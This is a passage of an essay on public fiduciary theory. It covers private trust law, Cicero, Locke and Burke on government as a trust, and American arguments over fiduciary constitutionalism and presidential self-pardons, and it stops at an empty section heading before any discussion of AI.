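# The state and its officials as fiduciaries: history, law, criticism and the question of powerful AI

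## What a fiduciary is, and what it means to call a government one

A fiduciary is a person or body that holds discretionary power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that other person's benefit. Trustees, guardians, company directors and solicitors are familiar examples. Public fiduciary theory is the view that states, or the officials who work for them, owe duties of the same kind to the people subject to their power. Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, in *Fiduciary Government* (2018), trace the idea from Plato and Cicero through Locke to the American founders. They find that scholars largely neglected it in the twentieth century, until the Australian jurist Paul Finn and others took it up again in the 1990s. Legal scholars have since applied it to judges, elections, administrative agencies and international law, and critics have replied that the comparison with private law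 is misleading. Judging that dispute requires some knowledge of the private law, which is stricter than most people expect.

### A trustee and a child

Suppose a woman leaves £300,000 to a friend, to manage for her six-year-old grandson and hand over when he turns eighteen. The woman is the settlor, who creates the trust and sets its terms. The friend is the trustee, and the boy is the beneficiary, for whose benefit the trustee must act. The bank treats the friend as the owner of the money, so he can invest it and move it between accounts, which the boy cannot do. But the friend may not treat the money as his own under the rules of equity. Equity is the body of law that the English Court of Chancery built up alongside the common law, and courts in many English-speaking countries still apply it. Trusts come from equity, as do the duties that judges later extended from trustees to directors,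 agents and others.

The friend owes the boy a duty of care, which means managing the fund with reasonable diligence and skill. In his lecture *The Content of Fiduciary Obligation* (2000), the Oxford lawyer Peter Birks explained that the usual standard is the care a prudent person of business would take, remembering that the money belongs to somebody else. The friend also owes a duty of loyalty, which means using his power for the boy and not for himself or a third party. This duty requires more than honesty. Birks cites an English case, reported in 1985, which held that trustees of an ordinary financial trust must not let their own politics or morals distract them from the beneficiaries' financial good. It would be odd to apply that rule unchanged to an elected minister.

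Under the no-conflict rule, a trustee may not act where his own interest conflicts with the beneficiary's. For example, he may not buy a cottage from the fund, even at a price he sincerely thinks fair, because he would be setting the price as seller and paying it as buyer. Under the no-profit rule, he may not keep a gain he makes from his position. Lawyers disagree about whether these are two rules or one. Birks thought the no-conflict rule nearly always determines which profits a trustee must give up. Fully informed consent from the beneficiary is a defence, but a six-year-old beneficiary cannot give it.

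The leading case, *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), has nearly these facts. A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, and the trustee took a new one for himself. Lord Chancellor King ordered him to assign it to the child and to account for the profits he had made since the renewal. King, who did not say there was any fraud, worried that if trustees could take a lease whenever a landlord turned the beneficiary down, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. He thought the trustee should have let this one run out, though he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have it. King had reason to be wary, because his predecessor, Lord Macclesfield, had invested litigants' money for his own profit during the South Sea Bubble, and King had presided over the trial that removed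 him.

Three centuries later the rule is about as strict. A fiduciary who profits from the position must account for the profit unless the principal gave fully informed consent, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*. The firm was discussing the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another v Rukhadze and others* (2025), which concerned three people whose principal had appointed them to pursue a lucrative business opportunity. They pursued it for themselves and earned around $170 million, according to Blackstone Chambers' note on *Rukhadze* (2025). The court had to decide whether fiduciaries must give up even profits they would have made without any breach. All seven justices declined to change the law, although three disagreed with the reasoning, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for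 profits* reports. The three fiduciaries had to hand over the whole sum, less a 25% allowance for their work.

An order of that kind is an account of profits. If the friend puts £50,000 of the boy's fund into his own shop and makes £20,000 on it, a court will make him hand over the £20,000 as well as return the capital. If he lends the £50,000 to a brother who loses it, there is no profit to hand over, and the friend must compensate the boy for the loss the breach caused. A court can also remove the friend and appoint someone else. Unlike most claims in private law, an account of profits does not require a loss.

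### Recognising a fiduciary

Trustees, executors, solicitors, agents, directors, guardians and parents are fiduciaries as a matter of course. For anyone else courts need a test, and the best-known one comes from a dissent in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Frame v. Smith and Smith* (1987). A father sued his former wife because she had repeatedly kept their three children from him, despite a court order giving him access. She had moved them as far as Colorado, diverted his letters and changed their surname and religion. He asked for $1 million in general damages alone. Five judges dismissed his claim, holding that Ontario's family legislation already had a full scheme for enforcing access and that lawsuits of this sort would not be in the children's interests.

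Justice Bertha Wilson dissented. She would have let the father sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and she described three features that fiduciary relationships tend to share:

- The fiduciary has scope to exercise some discretion or power.
- The fiduciary can use it unilaterally, in a way that affects the beneficiary's legal or practical interests.
- The beneficiary is peculiarly vulnerable to the person who holds it.

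Wilson's list appeals to people who write about government because a tax office or a prison service has all three features, but so does a mugger with a knife, who is not a fiduciary. The Supreme Court of Canada later adopted the list and narrowed it in *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), a claim by some 12,500 residents of long-term care homes against their provincial government. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that the three features are not a complete code and that vulnerability alone is not enough. Outside the established categories, a claimant must also show that the alleged fiduciary undertook, expressly or by implication, to act in the claimant's best interests. The claimant must belong to a defined class of people under the fiduciary's control and have a legal or substantial practical interest at stake. The mugger is excluded because he gave no undertaking, which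 is also the requirement that governments can most easily dispute.

Birks distinguished three degrees of altruism that the law may demand. At the lowest, a person must not harm another, which is all that a passing motorist owes the boy. At the next, a person must improve another's position. A tutor whom the trustee hires has to teach the boy properly, but may do it for the fee and may leave for a richer pupil. At the highest, a person must improve another's position disinterestedly, without regard to his own advantage, and Birks considered only this fiduciary. He thought "self-denial" a better name for it than "loyalty". Endicott (2018), in *The Public Trust*, adopts the three degrees but thinks "loyalty" a fair enough description of someone who meets the highest.

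Leib and Galoob argue in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016) that fiduciary norms govern how people deliberate and for what reasons they act, and require a fiduciary to keep looking for new information about the beneficiary's interests. A seller who delivers the goods on time has kept the contract, whatever the seller's reasons, but a trustee who picks investments by tossing a coin has failed the beneficiary even if they do well. This requirement is clear enough for a single trustee, but it is less clear what it would mean for a legislature of several hundred members to have the right reasons.

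### Who owes what to whom

People who call government a fiduciary may be making quite different claims. The most modest is that an official owes a fiduciary duty to the agency that employs them. A museum curator who rents out the galleries and pockets the money has wronged the museum, which can recover the profit just as a company can from a crooked director. Endicott, who gives this example, fully accepts the duty but rejects the wider theory, arguing that government serves a community and not a class of beneficiaries.

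A larger claim is that the state itself owes fiduciary duties to its citizens. In Finn's view, the state holds its power to govern in trust for the people. Evan Fox-Decent, a Canadian legal theorist, goes further and argues that a state has a fiduciary relationship with each person subject to its authority, including tourists and asylum seekers as well as citizens. He and the American scholar Evan Criddle add that states are also fiduciaries of humanity on a range of matters.

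Evidence for the modest claim does not establish the larger ones. Endicott points out that a police chief who steals police property infringes the rights of the force, not those of the people it protects. A long record of embezzlement convictions would show that officials owe honesty to their offices, but not whether the state owes loyalty to anyone. Canadian courts have largely settled that question as a matter of enforceable law. In the care-home case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments owe no fiduciary duty to the public as a whole, though they can owe one to particular people or groups in limited circumstances.

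A theorist who has settled on one of these claims must still decide whom the fiduciary serves and which private fiduciary to use as the model. Criddle and colleagues give the example of a state legislator, who could be a fiduciary for the citizens who voted for her, for everyone in her state, for the nation, or for a public that includes foreigners and people not yet born. She could also resemble either an agent, who follows the principal's present instructions, or a trustee, who has more room to rely on her own judgement. If most of her constituents tell her to vote for a tax cut, that is an order under the agent model but an opinion under the trustee model.

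Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds tidelands, navigable waters and, in some places, wildlife for the use of the public. The doctrine concerns particular natural resources, not political power in general. Rave (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles and the State*, lists it as one of several applications of fiduciary principles.

### Instance, analogy or metaphor

Writers also differ in how literally they mean the word. Suppose a senator buys shares because of something she heard in a closed committee. If public duty is a kind of fiduciary duty, she is a fiduciary just as a solicitor is, and the no-profit rule applies to her unless some other law exempts her. If public duty is only analogous to fiduciary duty, someone has to show that her position resembles a trustee's in the respects that justify the rule, for example that she faces the same temptation and that outsiders would struggle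 to catch her. If "trustee" is a metaphor, calling her one may be a good way to shame her, but it does not determine what she has to repay.

Writers have used all three versions. Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that state authority is literally fiduciary, because it has the properties that make any relationship fiduciary. Ethan Leib has argued by analogy that because public relationships involve the same trust, power, dependence and openness to abuse as private fiduciary ones, they carry similar duties, though those duties need translating. Other writers treat the idea much as philosophers treat the social contract, which nobody signed. They use it to turn attention from consent towards power and vulnerability. Endicott examines the literal version because the controversial conclusions come from it. He also notes that arguing from private law at all is awkward, because Birks had explained private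 fiduciaries by analogy with trustees, and the public version adds a second analogy to that one.

The word "trust" in an official document proves little about whether there is a trust that courts will enforce. Queen Victoria assigned war booty to the Secretary of State for India "in trust" for the soldiers of a campaign. In *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India* (1882), the House of Lords held that this did not make him a trustee whom a soldier could sue for a share. Lord O'Hagan, one of the judges, said there was "no magic in the word 'trust'". Lawyers use the terms "political trust" and "trust in the higher sense" for a governmental duty that is described as a trust but that the courts will not enforce.

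Scholars also disagree about where private fiduciary law stops. Leib and Kent (2021), in *Fiduciary Law and the Law of Public Office*, question the conventional line between public and private, which Leib had accepted in earlier work. If they are right, arguments by analogy from one side to the other may rest on a division that was never so clear. Worthington (2021), surveying a century of private fiduciary law, by contrast criticises the current readiness to merge fiduciaries with other holders of power, because their duties of loyalty differ significantly. Her criticism would be most damaging to the literal version of the theory, which requires the duties to be the same in kind.

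### What a beneficiary can do and a subject often cannot

The six-year-old boy in the example did not choose his trustee, but he does not have to keep him. An adult can sue on the boy's behalf, a judge can replace the trustee, and at eighteen the boy can take the money and end the relationship. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841, adult beneficiaries can sometimes end the trust and have the property transferred to them. A client who distrusts a solicitor can hire another.

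A person under the power of a state often has none of this. Endicott remarks that the citizens of France cannot wind up France and share out the property. He thinks fiduciary remedies against the state are impossible because the people can pursue them only through the state. Defenders of the theory think this same helplessness is why a state owes fiduciary duties at all. A court may refuse to hear the complaint, and the court is itself part of the state. An election can replace a minister but not the state, and children and most resident foreigners cannot vote in it. Someone who wants to leave needs another state to let them in, and is then subject to that state.

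## Government as a trust before 1800: Cicero, Locke and Burke

A person who can neither leave a state nor sue it is in some ways like a child with a guardian. Cicero, the Roman lawyer and statesman, made a similar comparison in *De Officiis* ("On Duties") in 44 BC. He took two rules from Plato: those who govern must look to the good of the citizens and forget their own, and they must care for the whole political body, not just one part of it. He wrote that running the state is like guardianship, which exists "for the benefit of those entrusted to one's care". The quotation is from Walter Miller's translation on Project Gutenberg, which renders *tutela*, the guardianship of Roman law, as "the office of a trustee".

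Roman law put fatherless children below puberty under a guardian. A father could name one in his will; otherwise the nearest male relative took the post or a magistrate appointed someone. The guardian managed the child's property, avoided risk and did not sell land. His power ended when a girl turned twelve or a boy fourteen. The *Institutes*, the Emperor Justinian's sixth-century textbook, as quoted by New Advent, defines *tutela*, or guardianship, as a power over a free person, given by law to protect someone too young to defend himself. The guardian supplied the capacity to use rights the child already had.

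On one reading of Cicero, the Roman people are the ward, the magistrates are the guardian, and the republic is the property, which the people own but cannot manage as a body. The analogy is imperfect because guardianship ends when a ward grows up, and Cicero set no point at which the Roman people would stop needing a guardian. In this passage he wrote more about favouritism than about theft. He argued that leaders who look after some citizens and neglect others cause party strife, which he blamed for Rome's civil wars.

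Cicero did not explain who would remove a bad guardian of the republic. Natelson (2001), in *The Government as Fiduciary*, argues that the reign of the emperor Trajan (AD 98–117) proves fiduciary government is feasible, and asks why modern America could not manage what an ancient empire with slow communications did. But Trajan's good conduct shows only that a ruler can choose to behave like a guardian, and it gave his subjects no way to make the next emperor do the same.

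### Locke on breach and forfeiture

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), did allow the people to remove the legislature, which he called "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends" (section 149). In Locke's view, when people give power in trust for a purpose, that purpose limits the power. If the holders manifestly neglect or oppose it, they forfeit the power. The power then returns to the people who gave it, and they may place it wherever they think safest.

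In sections 221 and 222 Locke explains what counts as a breach of trust. People join a political society to preserve their property, by which he means their lives, liberties and estates. Legislators therefore breach their trust when they try to make themselves masters of the people's property. A king does so when he sets up his own will as law, uses public money and offices to corrupt representatives, or rigs elections. Rulers who do this put themselves in a state of war with the people, who no longer owe them obedience. Locke also denies that legislators may transfer their lawmaking power to anyone else.

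Locke expected people to bear great mistakes and many inconvenient laws "without mutiny or murmur", and to resist only after "a long train of Abuses, Prevarications, and Artifices, all tending the same way" (section 225). In section 210 he describes a passenger whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, then notorious for its slave market. Cross winds and leaks sometimes force the captain off course, but he always returns to it. One turn to the south would prove very little, but eventually the passenger cannot help concluding where the ship is going. Locke also held that the people need not wait until they are in chains, because a remedy that comes only after tyranny is complete is a mockery (section 220).

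Locke also rules out force while the law can still help. He compares two robbers. One, sword in hand, demands Locke's purse on the highway, though it may hold less than a shilling. The other, a trustee of sorts, agrees to hold £100 while Locke gets off his horse, and then refuses to give it back. Locke may kill the first, because no court could restore his life, but he may not hurt the second, who took far more, because he can sue him (section 207).

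Forfeited power returns to the society as a whole, not to each individual (section 243). The people can then act as the supreme power themselves, set up a new legislature, or keep the old form and put it in new hands. They have no right to do any of this while the government keeps its trust, unless they granted the power for a limited time that has run out.

### Why he called it a trust

In Locke's theory, individuals make the social contract with one another when they form a society. The ruler is not a party to it. The society then gives power to a government on trust, which limits what a ruler can claim. If a family hires a builder, changes its mind halfway through and locks him out, he can sue for his lost profit. If the family complains about his work, he can reply that it paid him late. A king with a contract could likewise argue that his subjects had broken their side first.

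In Locke's scheme the people are both the settlor, since they give the power, and the beneficiary, since it exists for their good. The ruler, as trustee, owes them duties but has no bargain to enforce against them and no benefit of his own to claim. On Locke's account, the people could not have agreed to harsher terms either, because nobody has a right to destroy himself and so nobody can give a ruler the right to destroy him (section 168).

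In section 240, Locke's comparison with private law fits a deputy better than a trustee. He asks who should judge whether a "Trustee or Deputy" has acted well, if not the person who deputed him and can discard him. A merchant can dismiss an agent he distrusts. But a settlor who has put money into a trust usually cannot take it back because she thinks the trustee is doing badly, and a beneficiary who thinks so has to persuade a court. Locke gives the people the merchant's powers in section 240, but in section 243 they are closer to the settlor, because they may not take power back from a government that keeps its trust.

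### No judge on earth

Locke wrote that "The People shall be Judge" of whether the government has kept its trust (section 240). If a prince and some of his subjects disagree on a serious matter where the law is silent or doubtful, the proper umpire is the body of the people. If the prince refuses that umpire, the only appeal left is to Heaven, which in practice means fighting (section 242). Locke acknowledged that when rulers set out to enslave or destroy their people, there can be "no Judge on Earth" between them (section 168).

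Locke's theory is weakest where it makes the people both judge and party in their dispute with the ruler. Thomas Hobbes, whom Criddle and colleagues place in the same tradition, had insisted that nobody can be both in the same case. A trustee facing removal by a court can hear the charges and answer them, but Locke's ruler faces a population that has already decided what he intends and may be wrong.

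Locke had several replies to the charge that he was encouraging rebellion. People are slow to give up forms of government they are used to (section 223). When rulers make them miserable enough, they revolt anyway, even if they were taught that kings are divine (section 224). Rulers who know they can lose power by abusing it have a reason to behave (section 226). These are predictions about how people act, and they partly answer the fear of too many revolts.

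Locke's arguments also suggest that there may be too few rebellions. He means to reassure readers when he says that one or two oppressed men can no more disturb a government than a madman can overturn a settled state (section 208). The oppression of "here and there an unfortunate Man" does not move the people (section 230). Such a man has a right to resist, but would probably die using it. If a government seizes the property of one small sect and everybody else feels safe, it will keep its power even though it has broken its trust. The sect's best hope is that others see the seizure as a precedent that threatens them too (section 209).

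Endicott calls Locke's account brilliant but objects that it reduces the public good to the preservation of the community, when a state can also do other worthwhile things, such as building bridges and running schools. He suggests that Locke may have narrowed the purpose of government because he wanted to justify resistance. That seems plausible, since, as Endicott also notes, rebellion cannot be the answer to every failure to promote the public good. A government that lets a bridge collapse has failed in its duty, but that failure does not justify a civil war. Locke could have given government more duties if a court had been able to enforce them, for example by ordering repairs.

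### A legal trust or a figure of speech

Legal scholars disagree about how literally to take a trust that no court enforces. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (Bray and Miller, 2020) argues that the language is figurative and that modern lawyers take it too literally. It points out that in Locke the people enforce the trust, by election or in extreme cases by rebellion, and that a private trust involves a transfer of property on specified terms, which public office does not. It also observes that Cicero wrote only that government is *like* guardianship, and argues that so learned a lawyer would have avoided figurative language if he had meant a legal duty.

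Paul Finn, by contrast, denied that the trusteeship of government is only a metaphor. Leib and Kent give some historical support to a more legal reading. They describe an English law of public office, made up of rules, oaths and practices, that developed over centuries and became settled in important ways in the seventeenth century. It required officials to serve the public good rather than their private interests, and it often used the language of trust, guardianship and account. So "trust" already had a legal use in relation to public office when Locke published, and he probably did not choose the word merely as decoration. But the law that Leib and Kent describe governed executive officers, while Locke's boldest claim was about the legislature, which answered to no court.

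Locke's text is best read as an argument by analogy. In section 240, he asks why, if it is reasonable for a private man to judge his own trustee or deputy, it should be otherwise where the welfare of millions is at stake. The argument relies on private trusts and agencies being real and familiar, but it does not require the Court of Chancery to have any power over Parliament. In the terms that later lawyers used, Locke describes a political trust, for which the remedy is resistance instead of a lawsuit.

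### Burke and the East India Company

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, tried in the 1780s to enforce a trust without a revolt. The East India Company, a trading company, governed large parts of India under a charter. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put that government under commissioners appointed by Parliament. Opponents called the bill an attack on chartered rights. Burke had made much the same objection to government control of the Company ten years earlier, but said better information had changed his mind.

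In his speech of 1 December 1783, which appears in *Select Works of Edmund Burke* (1999), Burke conceded that the East India Company had honestly bought its rights, which allowed it to collect £7 million a year, command 60,000 soldiers and dispose of the lives and fortunes of thirty million people. But he argued that all political power over others is artificial, because people are naturally equal, and so its holders must use it ultimately for the benefit of those under it. Such power is therefore held in trust, and he called accountability "of the very essence of every trust". He also held that the power must cease altogether when it departs substantially from its purpose.

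So far this is close to section 149 of the *Second Treatise*, except that Burke has Parliament, rather than the people, take the power back. He called the Company's authority a derivative trust. Parliament had granted it, so Parliament could call the Company to account and, if necessary, take the power back. Burke argued that the Company's payments did not change this. Parliament had sold its authority but not its control, since it had no right to "make a market of our duties". If anything, the sale gave Parliament a stronger reason to intervene, so that it would not seem to have sold the blood of millions.

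He did not think that any abuse would justify taking over. He wanted to see four conditions met:

- The abuse affected something great and important.
- The abuse was itself a great one.
- It was habitual, not accidental.
- The Company, as it then stood, could not be cured of it.

The threshold is about as high as Locke's "long train of abuses", but it is easier to apply because a legislature can take evidence on each condition. Burke had sat on the Commons committee that investigated Bengal, and he refused to condemn the Company merely on the theory that merchants cannot govern. He said he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen, and statesmen with the minds of pedlars.

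Even the bill's supporters were not entirely clear about whom the trust was meant to benefit. The bill's full title, printed on the cover of Fox's *Substance of the speech of the Right Honourable Charles James Fox* (1783), listed "the proprietors" (the Company's shareholders) and "the public" as beneficiaries. It did not mention the people of India, whose interests Burke accused the bill's opponents of ignoring. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords defeated it after George III privately made his opposition known, and the King then dismissed the ministry.

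### The trial of Warren Hastings

Burke next turned to impeachment, in which the House of Commons accuses an official and the House of Lords tries him. The trial of Warren Hastings, the Company's former Governor-General of Bengal, lasted from 1788 to 1795. Burke prosecuted for the sake of people who had no vote in Britain and no say in whether the case went ahead. His role resembled that of an adult who sues on behalf of a child, except that no court had appointed him and the people he acted for could not replace him.

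The Lords acquitted Hastings. Francis Canavan, who edited the volume of Burke's *Select Works* that contains the India speech, notes that historians have disputed many of Burke's charges on the facts. They also dispute whether the prosecution had much effect on how Britain later governed India. The verdict is therefore hard to use as evidence about impeachment. If Hastings had not done what Burke alleged, the Lords were right to acquit him, and the trial gave him a chance to answer the charges, which Locke's king would not get. But the trial took seven years, which is a heavy burden on an innocent man and a long time for a guilty man's victims to wait for a remedy.

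### The member for Bristol

Burke did not think a representative had to take orders from the people who elected him. He said so to the voters of Bristol on 3 November 1774, just after winning a seat there. Henry Cruger, the other new member, had told the same audience that he thought voters' instructions should be binding. Burke said that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always prefer their interest to his own, but that he also owes them his judgement, and a member who gives it up to suit their opinion "betrays, instead of serving" them.

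Burke argued that the voters' will ought to prevail if government were a matter of will, but he thought it a matter of reason. Instructions from voters would settle a question before the debate, and the people deciding might be three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. He also saw Parliament as an assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from rival ones. Locke had made a similar point in section 222, writing that members who promise their votes before they hear the debate cannot do their job, though he was objecting to kings who fixed elections rather than to voters.

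On this view a representative resembles a trustee more than an agent, and the voters' remedy is to choose somebody else. Burke soon gave Bristol's voters reason to do so by voting to relax restrictions on Irish trade, which the city's merchants expected to cost them money, and by supporting a bill to relieve insolvent debtors. By the election of 1780 he plainly could not win, so he withdrew and stayed in Parliament by accepting a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. He had told the voters in 1774 that his judgement was "a trust from Providence", for whose abuse he was deeply answerable, but they were now unlikely to be able to enforce that trust.

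### Revolt and impeachment compared

In the India speech Burke said that Parliament's own authority was as much a trust as the Company's, and that his principle applied to power "vested in the highest hands". He did not conclude that the people could take such power back whenever they judged its holders had abused it. He agreed that government rests on consent but, as Canavan explains, he thought people have a moral duty to consent to a government that serves their welfare. He did not derive their consent from an individual right of self-government in a state of nature. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) he denied that the English had a general right to dismiss their kings for misconduct, and he treated revolution as a last resort. He judged the Americans less harshly. He had opposed the policies that drove them to revolt, and he accepted their independence when it came.

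Burke's position works well for the East India Company, which had Parliament above it, but it leaves nobody to enforce the highest trust except in an extreme case. Locke's remedy, revolt, is strongest there because it can remove a king or a whole legislature, which impeachment could not do. But a revolt needs a majority who feel the injury and are willing to fight. They may act on suspicion, and a revolt is a very poor way to find out whether a particular governor took a particular bribe.

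Impeachment allowed Parliament to examine that sort of question charge by charge, without interrupting the work of the courts and tax offices. It could also be used on behalf of people who had no vote and little chance of winning a war. But it depended on the Commons wanting to prosecute, and a conviction would have punished Hastings without changing the system under which his successors governed. Fox's bill would have changed that system, but it failed because of the king, whom Parliament could not impeach. Neither remedy gave a farmer in Bengal any claim to recover what the Company had taken from him, although sixty years earlier an English court had given the child in *Keech v. Sandford* his lease and the profits.

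## The US Constitution of 1787 as a fiduciary document

In the summer of 1787, while the House of Commons was preparing its case against Warren Hastings, delegates from twelve American states met in Philadelphia and drafted a constitution that also relied on impeachment. Two passages in Article II describe how a President should do the job. One requires a new President to swear or affirm that he will "faithfully execute the Office of President of the United States". The other, which lawyers call the Take Care Clause, provides that he "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

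Fiduciary constitutionalism is the view that the Constitution is a fiduciary document, or at least that it imposes fiduciary duties on people who hold office under it. Locke relied on an analogy and Burke on Parliament, but American supporters of this view can rely on a legal text that courts enforce. If they are right, a judge might be able to strike down an official act simply because it was disloyal.

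### A public trust or a power of attorney

The modern argument began largely with Robert Natelson. In *The Constitution and the Public Trust* (2004), he asked whether the founders' frequent references to a "public trust" were empty phrases or whether they meant to hold the federal government to fiduciary standards. He found that their favourite authors often wanted such standards for officials, and he traced the idea through the drafting and ratification of the Constitution. The Constitution mentions offices "of Trust", and Maryland's constitution of 1776 called everyone with legislative or executive power "the trustees of the public". This makes it very likely that the founders thought officials should serve the public, which hardly anybody disputes, but a judge could not tell from this alone which acts are invalid.

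In *"A Great Power of Attorney"* (2017), Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman proposed a more exact model, the power of attorney. This is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for him. When travel was slow, a landowner might sign one so that somebody in another colony could collect his rents. The title comes from James Iredell, who used the phrase to describe the Constitution at North Carolina's ratifying convention in 1788.

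Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*, a favourable review of the book, describes how the Constitution resembles a letter of attorney. Letters of attorney named the principal, sometimes explained their purpose at length, nearly always used the words "constitute" and "ordain", and then listed the agent's powers. The Constitution opens by naming "We the People" as the principal, states its purposes, uses the words "ordain and establish", and then lists what Congress may do.

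Lawson and Seidman therefore think the rules for reading powers of attorney are a good place to start when reading the Constitution. Under those rules, an agent managing an estate could lease the land, because leasing was incidental to managing it, but could not sell it without express permission. They read Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws the same way, as covering lesser powers that serve the listed ones but no great new power. Agents also had to follow instructions, act honestly and carefully, exercise their discretion in person, and treat beneficiaries of the same class impartially.

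The duty of impartiality leads to the book's most striking result. In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), the Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in the public schools of Washington, D.C. Because the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds the states and not the federal government, which controls Washington, the Court relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Law & Liberty's reviewer calls the opinion a muddle. On the fiduciary reading, Congress governed the city for black and white children alike, and it could not treat some of them worse without a reason connected with the welfare of all. The argument is neat, but the Constitution of 1788 accommodated slavery, so it is hard to believe that many of its first readers would have drawn the same conclusion. An originalist, who holds that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, could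 answer that this meaning may reach further than those readers expected.

In *The Elephant Problem*, Richard Primus (2019) answered the book with the fable of the blind men, one of whom feels an elephant's leg and decides that the animal is like a tree. Primus accepts that officials, like attorneys, use other people's power for other people's benefit, but he denies that lawyers should therefore read the Constitution using the rules for powers of attorney. He finds "virtually no evidence" that the founders thought of it on that model. He also points out that the book relies on Natelson for the claim that the founders saw the Constitution as a fiduciary document, does not defend its assumption that the original meaning is still the meaning today, and disclaims any conclusion about what courts should do.

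Primus adds that the analogy can free officials as well as restrain them. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's Attorney General, once told government lawyers to treat the people as their client and the Constitution as the client's instructions. Primus remarks that such a client never comes in person to tell the lawyers how to do their jobs.

Lawson and Seidman (2019), in *Authors' Response*, replied that they claimed only that certain readings follow if one views the Constitution as a fiduciary document. They wrote that they were interpreting a legal text as a hypothetical reasonable reader would have understood it, and that they did not see themselves as doing history. This avoids some of Primus's criticism, but a judge still needs a reason to view the Constitution that way.

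Scholars sympathetic to reading the Constitution as a fiduciary document disagree about what kind of document it is. Mikhail (2019) thinks it is closer to a corporate charter. Leib and Shugerman, in *Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2019), prefer to see it as a trust rather than a power of attorney, noting that the word "attorney" appears nowhere in the Constitution while "trust" appears four times, and that a power of attorney lapses when the principal dies.

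### The oaths of lesser officers

Andrew Kent, Ethan Leib and Jed Shugerman made a stronger historical case in 2019 by asking where the phrase "faithfully execute" came from. According to Meyler's *The President as Officer Not Sovereign* (2020), they concluded that the drafters took the phrase from the oaths of middle-ranking officials, not from the coronation oath of English kings.

Leib and Shugerman cite evidence from Magna Carta in 1215 to the American founding, including English statutes and cases, royal commissions, and many colonial charters. New Haven's government of 1643 imposed an oath on magistrates "for the faithful discharge of the trust committed to them" and provided for calling them to account. Georgia's charter of 1732 required officers to swear to "the faithful and due execution of their trust". Sheriffs, coroners and constables were under similar commands, and the same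 language appears in private trusts, wills and company charters.

The three scholars concluded from this record that an officer had to stay within his authority, could not use the office for his own gain, and had to work with diligence and care. A county tax collector, for example, could not collect a tax that the legislature had not imposed, keep part of the money, or leave half the county unvisited to save himself the travel. If the President's oath carried the same meaning, the President is an officer with a job to do under the law, and the two clauses limit his power instead of adding to it. Other clauses address particular temptations, such as payments, or emoluments, from foreign states.

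*Decus Et Tutamen* (2020), a response to their article, questions how much the evidence proves about obedience to statutes. The record covers more than five centuries and does not show that the drafters of 1787 knew most of it. Many medieval oaths were promises to achieve a goal, not to obey an existing law. Connecticut's Fundamental Orders of 1639 required officers to carry out only "wholsome" laws made by lawful authority, which seems to let officers judge which laws were wholesome.

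These objections to the medieval evidence are fair, but they are weaker against the oaths of the colonies and new states, because many delegates had held office there and had probably sworn one. The response also does not dispute the rule against self-dealing. It states, "No one asserts a legal right to self-deal from the Oval Office", though it adds that some Presidents flaunt their ability to do so.

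### Whether a President may pardon himself

Article II gives the President power to pardon federal offences "except in Cases of Impeachment". It makes no exception for his own crimes, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1871 that the power was granted "without limit". Leib and Shugerman nevertheless argue that a President may not pardon himself.

Suppose a President has evaded income tax for years and signs a pardon for himself on his last day in office. The next administration prosecutes him, he produces the pardon, and a judge has to decide whether it is valid.

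Leib and Shugerman argue that a president cannot validly pardon himself. They start from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's statement in 1927 that a pardon is no longer a "private act of grace" by whoever holds power but part of the constitutional scheme, granted because it will serve the public welfare. Congress cannot restrict the pardon power, but the Supreme Court held in *Schick v. Reed* (1974) that any limits on it "must be found in the Constitution itself". Leib and Shugerman find one in the president's oath and the Take Care Clause. If faithful execution rules out self-dealing, a self-pardon is as plain a breach as a trustee's purchase of property from the trust, because the president both grants the pardon and receives it. A judge should therefore disregard the pardon and let the prosecution continue.

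The records of the Philadelphia convention offer some support for the view that a President cannot pardon himself. Edmund Randolph wanted to exclude treason from the pardon power because "the President may himself be guilty" and the traitors might be his own instruments. James Wilson, who had introduced the phrase "faithful execution" into the draft, replied that a guilty President could be "impeached and prosecuted". That would have been a poor answer if the President could pardon himself first, so Wilson apparently did not think a President had that power.

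But nobody at the convention mentioned faithful execution as a limit on pardons, even when the delegates were worrying about treasonous Presidents. Leib and Shugerman suggest two reasons for this silence. The delegates, tired and short of time after a long summer, may not have worked out how every clause affected the others, and the surviving notes are incomplete. Leib and Shugerman rest their argument on the text, and add that Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution put the pardon power and the duty of faithful execution in the same section.

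They would also strike down pardons of a President's associates that are chiefly for the President's narrow self-interest and clearly against the public interest. They would not invalidate every pardon that helps the President, since fiduciary law has to tolerate some mixed motives. Bill Clinton's pardon of Marc Rich might have failed this test, because Rich's former wife had given significant sums to Clinton's library and to Hillary Clinton's Senate campaign.

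At the convention, Randolph raised the case of a President who pardons his accomplices. The convention still voted, eight states to two, to keep the broad pardon power, leaving impeachment and prosecution as the remedies. A judge could reasonably read that vote as support for a ban on self-pardons and as evidence against a rule voiding pardons for friends.

Leib and Shugerman allow one exception to their rule. If Congress made it a crime to exercise some presidential power, a President who believed in good faith that the statute was unconstitutional might validly pardon himself, "however paradoxical that seems". This exception could become large, because a President's lawyers could present many prosecutions as attacks on the presidency, though probably not one for tax evasion. The court would then have to decide whether he sincerely believed the statute was unconstitutional.

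### Bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law

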